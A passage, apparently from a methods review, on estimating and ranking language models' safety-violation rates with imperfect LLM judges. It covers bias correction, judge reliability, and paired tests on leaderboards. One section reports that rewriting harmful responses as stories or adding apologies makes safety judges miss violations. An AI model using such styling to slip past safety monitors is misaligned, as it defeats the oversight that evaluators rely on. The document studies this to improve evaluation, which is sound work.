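The Rogan–Gladen intervals covered almost the whole range of possible win rates, from 0 to 1. The raw judge's intervals were narrow, but for some combinations of judge and models they never contained the true win rate.

At low violation rates, the weight in PPI++ matters even more than in these tests. For Judge A and Model X, with unlimited judge labels, plain PPI has more than three times the variance of averaging the trusted labels, while PPI++ has about 10% less variance than averaging them.

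Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen, because PPI fails if the share of violations in the trusted sample differs from that in the test. In their simulations, the true violation rate was 50% in the test and between 25% and 75% in the trusted sample. PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed, while Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. The two papers address different kinds of trusted labels. PPI++ needs a fresh random sample from each model. Rogan–Gladen can reuse one trusted sample for many models, even if someone has added extra violations to it, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

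### Testing against a limit

Some testers want to know only whether a model's violation rate is below a limit, L. *Noisy but Valid* gives a certification test for this. The tester estimates TPR and FPR from a small human-labelled set, then calculates the rate the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit, FPR + J·L. The model passes if its measured rate is at least 1.645 standard errors below that value, which keeps the risk of passing an unsafe model at about 5%. The standard error includes the same three sources of uncertainty as the variance formula above.

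The paper's synthetic experiments use a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. With Judge A and 15 violations among the 100 human-labelled responses, a model would pass only if its corrected rate was below 14.3%. The threshold would be 17.9% for a test on the human labels alone, so adding the judge labels makes the test worse in this case. If the tester knew Judge A's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 23.8%.

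The paper calls this difference the "oracle gap", and it comes entirely from the small human-labelled set. The paper shows that the judge helps only when J² is large enough relative to the uncertainty about TPR and FPR. In its experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot responses, the test had clearly more power than one using human labels alone when the judge was good. Tests based on PPI usually had more power still, though none matched a test with known error rates.

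Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to estimate violation rates better from few human labels. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the violation rate, TPR and FPR that together best explain all the human and judge labels. With little data, it can produce implausible values for the TPR and FPR, so they restrict both to the 75% Bayesian intervals calculated from the human labels. This adds a small bias to the estimate but reduces its variance.

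On toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. The paper also tests a version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates the judge's error rates separately in each group. Its mean squared error was up to about 23% lower on the toxic comments and more than 30% lower on the unsafe responses. The gains were largest with few human labels. A 30% reduction has about the same effect as 43% more labels, which is useful, but the number of labels needed stays within the same order of magnitude. The paper does not test whether the method improves rankings.

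Their analysis confirms how much the FPR matters for safe models. If the restriction leads to an incorrect error rate, the resulting bias weights errors in the FPR and TPR in the ratio (1 − p) to p, where p is the violation rate. At a violation rate of 4%, a one-point error in the FPR causes 24 times as much bias as a one-point error in the TPR.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If the judge errs equally often on every model being ranked, the tester needs golden labels only to choose the judge and to confirm that its J is positive. Further golden labels cannot change the ranking after that, so the rest of the budget should go to evaluation samples.

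To estimate an absolute rate, the tester has to split the budget between golden labels and evaluation samples. The variance is smallest when the number of evaluation samples per golden label equals the square root of the product of two ratios. The first is the cost of a golden label divided by the cost of an evaluation sample. The second is the variance each evaluation sample contributes divided by the variance each golden label contributes, which is close to 1 for Judge A and Model X. If a golden label costs 100 times as much as an evaluation sample, the tester should therefore collect about ten evaluation samples per golden label. A budget equal to the cost of 1,000 golden labels would then buy about 900 golden labels and 9,500 evaluation samples, and Model X's corrected rate would have a standard error of 2.0 points.

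For the same budget, 1,000 trusted labels on Model X's own responses would give a standard error of 0.6 points. With a judge this weak and a rate this low, a tester who cares about only one model would do better without the judge. Judge A's 1,000 golden labels, with unlimited evaluation samples, give each model's rate about the same precision as 113 trusted labels from that model, so sharing the golden set takes fewer trusted labels than labeling each model separately when there are nine or more models. This again assumes equal error rates.

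If the judge's error rates may differ between models, a tester who wants a ranking needs trusted labels from every model. With PPI++ and unlimited judge labels, an 80% chance of ordering Models X and Y correctly takes about 147 trusted labels per model. If the error rates are equal, the same chance takes 1,360 judged responses per model. At the cost ratio above, the judged responses cost about one-eleventh as much as the trusted labels, but real judges' error rates often do differ between models.

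For close pairs, checking the assumption takes more trusted labels than measuring the violation rates directly. To have 80% power to detect the 1.3-point difference in FPR that would make Judge A reverse the ranking of Models X and Y, the tester would need trusted labels for more than 11,000 harmless responses from each model. Measuring the two violation rates without a judge takes 1,860.

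## Experiments with real judges: errors that more samples do not remove

Most of the calculations so far assumed that a judge errs equally often on every model. Real judges often err more on some models than on others, and a larger sample can then make a wrong ranking more likely.

### A wrong order that more responses confirm

Suppose Models X and Y again have violation rates of 4% and 6%. The judge has an FPR of 5% on both, but it catches 95% of Model X's violations and only 60% of Model Y's, perhaps because Model Y's are buried in long stories. The long-run measured rate is 5% + 0.90 × 4% = 8.6% for Model X and 5% + 0.55 × 6% = 8.3% for Model Y, so Model Y looks slightly safer even though it is less safe.

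| n per model | Chance of the right order, TPR 0.60 on both models | Chance of the right order, TPR 0.95 on Model X and 0.60 on Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 66% | 46% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 14% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | below 0.1% |

At n = 200, the ranking is close to random because sampling noise hides the 0.3-point difference in the wrong direction that the judge's errors produce. Collecting more responses reduces the noise but not the judge's errors. A significance test does not guard against these errors because it only tests whether the measured rates differ. The tester has a 19% chance of finding a significant difference in the wrong direction at n = 20,000, and a 93% chance at n = 200,000.

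When violations are rare, reversing a ranking takes a large difference in TPR but only a small difference in FPR. In this example, the TPR has to be about 28 points higher on Model X than on Model Y. If the TPR were 0.60 on both, an FPR 1.2 points higher on Model X would be enough. Having people check every flagged response would remove the false alarms but would not correct for a difference in TPR. Here the tester would confirm violations in 3.8% of Model X's responses and 3.6% of Model Y's.

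### Two models and one shared correction

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler of Indeed studies how unequal error rates affect corrected estimates by simulating two models whose true accuracies differ by 5 points and a judge whose J differs between them. He compares the raw difference with three corrected ones: Rogan–Gladen with one golden set for both models, Rogan–Gladen with a golden set for each, and PPI++, which uses trusted labels for each model's outputs.

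With the difference in J fixed at 0.05, the shared correction produced 95% intervals that missed the true difference too often, even at moderate J, and missed it more often as J fell. PPI++ intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time throughout. Fiedler then fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. When the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias than the raw labels, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

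Fiedler derives the bias that a model's corrected rate acquires when the golden labels come from another model. Restated for violations, it is

[p × (difference in TPR) + (1 − p) × (difference in FPR)] / J,

where J is the judge's value on the model that supplied the labels. If the golden labels in the example above came only from Model Y, Model X's corrected rate would be too high by 0.04 × 0.35 / 0.55, or 2.5 points. The tester would report 6.5% for Model X and 6.0% for Model Y. Fiedler also proves that PPI++ turns into the Rogan–Gladen formula if it has to share labels across models, so switching estimators does not avoid the division by J.

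Real judges produced the same failure on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions whose answer key gives a true label for every response. Fiedler compared two models of similar accuracy, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. A third of the questions served as the golden set. The shared correction used golden labels for Qwen's responses only, as a tester might when comparing a new model with one whose responses people have already labelled.

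In the table, J is the share of correct solutions the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect solutions it accepts. Differences are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True difference | Raw | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | +0.137 |
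| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | +0.011 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 | +0.010 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | +0.044 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 | +0.055 |

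Gemma 3 was the better model in biology, but both judges ranked it lower. The intervals for the raw and shared estimates all excluded zero. The judges accepted about 75% of Gemma's correct solutions and about 98% of Qwen's. If these error rates held for an unlimited number of questions, the raw difference would settle at about −0.16 with Mistral Large and −0.12 with Gemma 4. More questions would only have narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

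In math, the two models were practically tied, yet the raw and shared estimates again favoured Qwen, with intervals that excluded zero. In all eight comparisons, the shared correction made the raw difference larger without changing its sign. Some raw differences were accurate by luck. In law, for example, Mistral Large estimated both models' accuracy at about 70% when it was just over 30%, and the two errors cancelled.

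PPI++ had the wrong sign only in the near-tie in math, where its intervals contained the true difference. In biology, it had the right sign but overstated the difference, and most of its intervals excluded the true value. An unlucky golden set may explain the overstatement, because both judges used the same split of the questions and PPI++ relies mostly on the trusted labels when J is this low.

Fiedler recommends that testers report each model's J and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. In biology, both intervals for the difference were far from zero, which was a clear warning against the shared correction. In math, both intervals included zero, but the shared correction was still wrong.

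One reason is that equal values of J do not imply equal error rates. Suppose a judge is stricter with Model X, with a TPR of 0.63 and an FPR of 8%, against 0.60 and 5% on Model Y. J is 0.55 on both, but the measured rates, 10.2% for Model X and 8.3% for Model Y, are in the wrong order. With Mistral Large in math, the interval for the difference in J included zero (−0.253 to 0.016), but the interval for the difference in the share of correct solutions accepted did not (−0.099 to −0.021). Testers should therefore compare the TPR and FPR separately. Under Fiedler's checklist, testers report both rates and make a weaker claim when the rates look bad.

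### A ceiling on reliability with one judge

Fiedler's study covers two models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) covers many more and measures how much judges differ in the models they favour. Nine judges made about 350,000 judgments on four sets of items. Three sets were public tests of chatbot responses (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2), and Anand chose the fourth because systems' scores on it varied widely. Most sets had 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Every judge scored every system's response to every item three times, rating quality from 0 to 5 rather than labelling violations.

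This crossed design lets Anand divide the error in the difference between systems into four parts. With n items, k judges and r repeated scores, the error variance of a system's average score is

V_item/n + V_judge/k + V_both/(nk) + V_repeat/(nkr).

V_item measures how much the systems' relative scores change from item to item, and V_judge measures how much they change from judge to judge. V_both measures changes specific to particular combinations of item and judge, and V_repeat measures the variation when a judge scores the same response again. A judge that is equally strict with every system adds nothing to V_judge, because its strictness cancels out when the systems are compared.

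Three of the four terms shrink as n grows. V_judge/k does not, because a judge that favours a system favours it on new items too. Anand measures **reliability** as V_system/(V_system + error variance), where V_system is the variance of the systems' true scores. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability approaches

V_system/(V_system + V_judge),

which is the ceiling for that judge and set of items.

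The ceiling depends on which judges count as candidates. Anand's nine included a deliberately weak judge, an older model and a duplicate of another judge, so the main results use the other six, all current models. The last column converts the ceiling for those six into the share of pairs in the right order, assuming normally distributed scores. The right order is the one that the average of all candidate judges would give.

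| Items | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine, six) | Pairs in the right order at the ceiling, six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2, 1 | 91% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2, 1 | 91% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7, 3 | 86% |
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25, 5 | 85% |

The number of judges needed is calculated for 30 items and three repeats. The conventional threshold for acceptable reliability is 0.8, which a single current judge cannot reach on MT-Bench with any number of items.

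Adding a second judge often helps more than adding items. On three of the four sets in the nine-judge analysis, two judges scoring 30 items were more reliable than one judge scoring any number of items. On the fourth, AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 items to match two judges with 30.

Error bars are too narrow when they don't account for the judge. When Anand resampled only the items, the intervals were 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow. Neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by only about 0.01 points on average. One judge would put such a pair in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and three judges would do little better.

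When Anand had four judges compare each system's responses with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, instead of scoring them one at a time, the ceiling rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000), close to the maximum of 1. The analysis used 24 items and only 11 systems remained in it, but even the lower end of the interval is above every single-judge ceiling in the table. Pairwise judging has its own bias, since systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their response came first.

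No one appears to have run the same experiment with violation labels, but the formula shows that a small variation in a judge's error rates between models would cause a problem. Suppose Judge A labels five models with true rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. The true rates have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which Judge A reduces to 1.7. If its FPR varies between models with a standard deviation of 1 point, the ceiling is about 0.77, and with a standard deviation of 2 points it is 0.46.

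High reliability also does not guarantee the correct ranking, because judges can agree on a mistake. Anand tested this on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that experts have rated. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, which means that the share of pairs ranked in the same order as the experts ranked them rose from about 80% to 86%.

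### How style changes a safety judge's errors

Safety judges can make different errors on two models simply because the models write differently. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news items or stories. Human annotators agreed with the original labels on at least 99% of the rewritten responses. The bullet points made little difference to the four judges, but the stories changed their error rates considerably:

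| Judge | TPR, original | TPR, stories | FPR, original | FPR, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA Guard | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The HarmBench judge missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% of the same responses rewritten as stories. If Model Y wrote stories and Model X did not, this judge would in the long run measure violation rates of 24.6% for Model X and 17.0% for Model Y, although Model Y violates the policy more often. ShieldGemma and WildGuard would also reverse the order, while LLaMA Guard would keep it but exaggerate the difference.

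These reversals come largely from the lower FPR on stories. The evidence for that drop is thin, because it amounts to only three or four of the 50 harmless responses for each judge. The 12 additional violations that the HarmBench judge missed are stronger evidence of a style effect.

Superficial phrases can have a similar effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models which of two responses was safer. When two harmful responses were identical except that one began with an apology, GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the one with the apology. In comparisons between different models' responses, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Judges that agreed more often with human annotators were not necessarily less sensitive to such phrases. The tests were pairwise, so they do not measure TPR or FPR. But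 models differ in how often they apologise, so this sensitivity could still affect their ranking.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, found that safety judges' accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses. It warns that a model may seem robust only because its style leads judges to miss violations. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.38 for its own judges, and cautions that their errors may vary between systems and so may not cancel in comparisons.

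### Better rubrics

A clearer rubric can make a judge more accurate, and a judge with a higher J tolerates larger differences in its error rates. On MT-Bench, Anand replaced a generic rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for some categories. With the same systems, items and judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. The new rubric added no cost per judgment, but it did not remove the ceiling.

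The wording of a rubric can also create differences between models. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave the same judge model 12 different prompts, and the share of responses it labelled harmful changed by as much as 24.2 percentage points. The prompts affected some models more than others, which changed the ranking. Three of the 15 pairs of models reversed in over half the cases, though some of these pairs may have been nearly tied. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.89, so about 94% of pairs kept their order.

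Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning and asked judges to apply it to the actions of AI agents. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes that occurred when the same judge ran again. For a more capable judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, Weng et al. classed 31% of the changed verdicts as unreasonable, because they concerned clear cases and rewrites with the same meaning. But these rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than a rerun did, so the changes may be random noise, which a larger sample can average out.

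A rubric also helps only if the judge follows it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their evaluations when the stated definition of safety differed from their default. Rewriting the rubric may therefore achieve little for a tester with an unusual policy. A good rubric raises the limit on ranking accuracy, so adding samples keeps helping for longer, but none of these studies shows that it makes a judge's error rates equal across models.

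### Several judges

Averaging k judges divides V_judge by k. Anand checked this by grouping judges into panels of two or three, and the variation between panels matched the prediction closely.

If k judges each label every response, judging costs k times as much as with one judge. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating the judges instead. With five judges, Judge 1 labels the responses to the first prompt, Judge 2 those to the second, and so on, starting again with Judge 1 at the sixth. Each judge labels a fifth of every model's responses, so each model's average contains the same mix of judges. The total number of judgments is the same as with a single judge.

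The experiment used MT-Bench, with three models, five judges and 12,000 scores. A single judge's bias differed between models by up to 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10. As a judge, Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself first of the three models, while the other judges together ranked it last. With 80 questions and one judge chosen at random, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's score. The paper proves that adding questions does not reduce the variance due to the choice of judge. With five judgments per question, rotating judges lowered the variance by about 30% to 35% compared with choosing a judge at random for each response.

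Rotation cancels the bias exactly, as the paper says, only relative to the average of the five judges, because the paper defines each judge's bias as its distance from that average. If all five judges miss violations embedded in Model Y's stories, rotation does not remove this error. With violation labels, rotation also gives each model the average of the judges' values of J, so a weak judge in the pool shrinks the measured differences between models.

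Judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. With the same adjustment as for families of similar prompts, the panel is equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.18, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones on its main dataset and 2.89 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences.

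These correlations describe errors on single items, and the judges on a panel could share such errors without favouring the same models. Fiedler's biology results show that judges can also share a bias for a model. The two judges put the difference at −0.127 and −0.115, so their average would have been about as wrong as either. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose judges with opposite biases for their panel, which was much less sensitive to superficial phrases than single judges were but was still influenced by apologies.

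Using several judges therefore restores part of the benefit of a larger sample. More responses reduce the error until only the judges' shared bias remains, and the size of that bias cannot be measured from how often the judges agree. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so a mixed panel is less likely to share a bias.

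### Golden labels for each model

Trusted labels from every model can remove a bias that all the judges share, because they measure that bias directly. In the example at the start of this section, the chance of ranking the two models correctly is 14% with 20,000 judged responses per model and no trusted labels. If people label a random sample of about 120 responses from each model, and the judge labels a very large number of others, PPI++ would rank the models correctly about 80% of the time. With 500 trusted labels per model, this rises to about 96%.

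As with equal error rates, the judge saves few trusted labels. Without it, the same 80% chance takes 168 trusted labels per model. The trusted sample is therefore the one that has to grow. In Fiedler's study, doubling the number of trusted labels narrowed the PPI++ interval for the difference in math with Mistral Large from [−0.084, 0.059] to [−0.050, 0.034].

Rogan–Gladen with a separate golden set for each model also removes the bias in large samples, but its estimates can be too imprecise to use. In biology, where J was close to zero for Gemma 3, the method's interval for the difference ran from −0.635 to 0.528 with Mistral Large.

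Golden labels also go out of date. A new version of a model may write in a different style, and new prompts may bring out different violations. Fiedler warns that if the labelled responses differ from those in the test, the correction can be biased in a way that is not detectable from J or the difference in J.

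## Re-analyses of public leaderboards: how many rankings the data can support

Many public leaderboards score answers against an answer key, so judge errors cannot affect them. Re-analyses of these leaderboards show how much of a published ranking the number of questions alone can support. Most leaderboards also give every model the same questions, which changes the sample-size calculation.

### When both models answer the same prompts

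For each prompt, let D be 1 if only Model Y violates the policy, −1 if only Model X does, and 0 if both or neither do. The average of D is the difference between the two rates, and its variance for a single prompt is

p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) − 2·Cov.

The covariance, Cov, is the share of prompts on which both models violate the policy minus p1·p2. It is zero for independent samples and positive if both models tend to violate the policy on the same prompts. If b is the share of prompts on which only Model X violates the policy and c the share on which only Model Y does, the same variance equals b + c − (c − b)², so it depends only on the prompts where the models disagree.

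Suppose a tester sends the same 500 prompts to both models and the judge never errs:

| | Model Y violates | Model Y does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model X violates | 15 | 5 |
| Model X does not | 15 | 465 |

The two violation rates are 4% and 6%. If the tester ignores the pairing, the standard error of the difference is 1.38 points and the p-value is 0.15. Accounting for the pairing reduces the variance per prompt from 0.0948 to 0.0396 and the standard error to 0.89 points, which gives a p-value of 0.025.

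**McNemar's test** uses only the 20 disagreements and gives nearly the same result. If the models were equally safe, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is (15 − 5)²/(15 + 5) = 5, and its square root, 2.24, exceeds the threshold of 1.96. The exact version computes the probability that 20 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5, which is 4.1%.

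With this much overlap, the tester needs about 780 prompts for 80% power, instead of 1,860 per model, and the chance of ranking the two models correctly at n = 200 rises from 82% to 92%. If Model Y failed on every prompt that Model X failed on, 385 prompts would be enough. If the two never failed on the same prompt, the tester would need about 1,950, slightly more than with independent samples.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the paired variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests scored for correctness. On many of these tests, it was close to p(1 − p), about half the variance for independent samples, because models of similar ability tend to get the same questions wrong.

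### Pairs that a leaderboard cannot resolve

Kotawala applied the paired calculation to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The first data set covers five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests, which gives ten pairs per test and 40 in total. A pair is resolved if its resolution ratio is at least 1, meaning that the test had at least as many questions as are needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power.

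Eleven of the 40 pairs were unresolved: all 7 pairs within 2 points of each other and 4 of the 10 pairs between 2 and 5 points apart. All 23 pairs with larger gaps were resolved. Comparing two models item by item cut the required sample by a median factor of 2.15, and more pairs would have been unresolved without it. As a check, Kotawala drew random samples of the calculated size for three pairs, and the difference was significant by McNemar's test in 80% to 83% of the draws.

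The second data set has the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved, and six were when Kotawala grouped the questions by subject:

| Places | Gap in points | Questions only one model got right (higher, lower) | Questions needed | Needed if grouped by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 253, 111 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 284, 76 | 778 | 778 |
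| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 32, 20 | 34,092 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 1,871, 1,076 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 1,680, 1,454 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 1,449, 1,439 | 2.7 million | 31 million |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 352, 242 | 4,628 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 787, 684 | 13,086 | 24,632 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 1,227, 1,200 | 314,370 | 1.1 million |

The seventh and eighth models are about as far apart as the eighth and ninth, but ranking the eighth and ninth reliably takes nearly three times as many questions. They disagree on 1,471 questions, compared with 594 for the seventh and eighth, so chance is more likely to produce a gap of that size.

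An unresolved pair may still be in the right order. The eighth and ninth models differ significantly (p = 0.007), although the test was slightly too small to count them as resolved. If every gap was equally plausible beforehand and the questions are independent, the counts give a 99.6% probability that the eighth model really is better than the ninth. The corresponding probabilities for the other three unresolved pairs are 95% (third and fourth), 71% (ninth and tenth) and 57% (sixth and seventh). Among all nine neighbouring pairs, about 0.8 are expected to be in the wrong order.

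Grouping by subject matters most for the fourth and fifth models. Much of their 6.6-point gap comes from particular subjects, so a different selection of subjects could change the gap considerably. More questions from the same 14 subjects would not help. At about 860 questions per subject, the 13,621 questions in the table correspond to about 16 subjects.

Whether to make this correction depends on what the ranking is meant to describe. *GYROval* (2026), which describes a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites econometric work showing that the need for clustering comes from how the data were sampled, not from correlation alone. A reader who cares only about these 14 subjects can keep the count of four. Someone who treats them as a sample of all possible subjects should use the higher count, although 14 groups is well below the 50 or so that *GYROval* gives as the usual minimum for reliable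 clustered standard errors. When Kotawala resampled the subjects, five pairs were unresolved in 45% of the resamples and six in 55%.

### An error of a factor of two

Kotawala shows that a shortcut for calculating sample sizes for paired data can give half the correct number. The shortcut is to take the sample size from an ordinary calculator, one not made for paired data, and multiply it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions when the correct number is 1,028.

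The shortcut starts from 7.85/h², where h is Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions. For close rates, this is approximately 7.85·p(1 − p)/Δ², which includes only one model's variance. The difference between two models includes the variance of both, so the starting figure should be twice as large.

Kotawala reports that Cohen's 1988 textbook formula, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr all return the smaller figure, 736 per model. This is doubtful, at least for pwr, whose function for two proportions returns the larger figure. A tester can check a calculator by entering 65% and 60% as independent samples, which should give about 1,470 per model. If it gives about 736, the calculator is comparing one model with a fixed rate, and the tester needs to double the result before adjusting for the correlation. Kotawala does not claim that published evaluations contain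 this error.

### Rankings from part of a benchmark

Another way to study sample size is to rank models on a small part of a benchmark and compare the result with the full ranking. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, did this with 366 to 470 models on four benchmarks, using subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions. For each subset size, they found the smallest gap in score at which the subset put two models in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time.

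This gap was 20 points with 10 random questions from MMLU and 2 points with 500. The 500-question result is close to the theoretical value. If accuracy is near 50% and the paired variance is what Wang found, it takes about 440 questions to have an 80% chance of correctly ordering two models that are 2 points apart.

Specialised methods for choosing questions helped only when there were few questions. From about 250 questions on, random selection did about as well. Similar models remained hard to rank. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of pairs were too close to order reliably with 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, and 21% were still too close for most methods with 1,000.

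Other benchmarks report overall rank correlations, which can be high even when the order of closely matched models is uncertain. In *GISTBench* (2026), a test of how well models infer users' interests, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.96 with 10 of the 982 users and rounded to 1.00 with 200. In *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, the correlation was 0.987 with 200 of the 496 items. However, the ranking for one behaviour, which was relevant in only 6% to 29% of conversations, needed at least 300 items to become stable. This result is the most comparable to a violation rate, because violations are also rare.

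Subsampling takes the full benchmark's score as the true value, although the benchmark is itself a sample. A random 300 of 496 items makes up most of the full set, so its score typically differs from the full score by only about 63% as much as it differs from the long-run rate. Rankings therefore appear to stabilize at smaller sample sizes than they would on new items.

### What changes for violation rates

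These benchmarks all score right answers or other qualities, not violations. The same paired calculations apply to violations, since a violation label is also 0 or 1, but the models disagree on far fewer prompts. The exact version of McNemar's test cannot reach significance with fewer than six disagreements, even if all of them favor the same model. If two models have violation rates of 0.4% and 0.6% and the same degree of overlap as in the example above, they disagree on one prompt in 250, so a tester needs 1,500 prompts to expect six disagreements and about 7,800 to reach 80% power. Independent samples would require far more, at 19,500 prompts per model, but 7,800 is still more than most prompt sets contain.

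The median saving of 2.15 may not carry over, because it depends on how often two models fail on the same prompts, and well-trained models could have quite different weaknesses.

An imperfect judge also removes most of the benefit of pairing. If Judge A labels the responses of Models X and Y, and its errors on the two models are unrelated, the covariance between the labels is J² times the true covariance, or 0.010 instead of 0.028. False alarms also raise the variance of each model's labels. Pairing then reduces the number of prompts needed for 80% power only from 15,100 to about 14,000. Pairing would help more if the same prompts tended to cause false alarms for both models, for example because they mention weapons.

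### Why 10 responses to 100 prompts are not worth 1,000 prompts

For Models X and Y, suppose the correlation between two responses by one model to the same prompt is 0.7, and the models' overlap is as in the table of 500 prompts. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Design | Model X's rate | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 response each | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| 100 prompts, 10 responses each | 1.67 | 1.18 |
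| 1,000 prompts, 1 response each | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The 1,000 responses to 100 prompts give an estimate of Model X's rate only about as precise as 137 prompts with one response each would. A tester who treated the responses as independent would report a standard error of 0.62 points instead of the correct 1.67. Miller recommends averaging the responses to each prompt and computing the standard error from those averages.

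The repeated responses help more when comparing two models, where they are equivalent to about 283 prompts. Some prompts are harder than others, but this variation cancels when both models answer the same prompts. The remaining variation comes mostly from the randomness of individual responses, which repetition reduces. Wang found that this randomness usually made up the larger part of the paired variance on tests scored for correctness. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference between typical models was about 11 points for independent samples, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many answers per question.

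In published studies, the effective sample size for a single rate can be far smaller than the number of responses. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set was worth about 1,716 independent responses, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one measurement had 670 judged responses but only 52 distinct prompts after the researchers merged paraphrases.

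The same correction would be a mistake when comparing models on shared prompts. *Who Gets Named* (2026) points out that sharing prompts makes the comparison more precise, so dividing by the ordinary design effect corrects in the wrong direction. The tester should calculate the difference between the models on each prompt and treat the prompts as the sample, or the families of prompts if they come in families.

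### Comparing many models at once

Applying the Bonferroni correction to the 40 pairs in Kotawala's first data set increased the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.11 and the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14.

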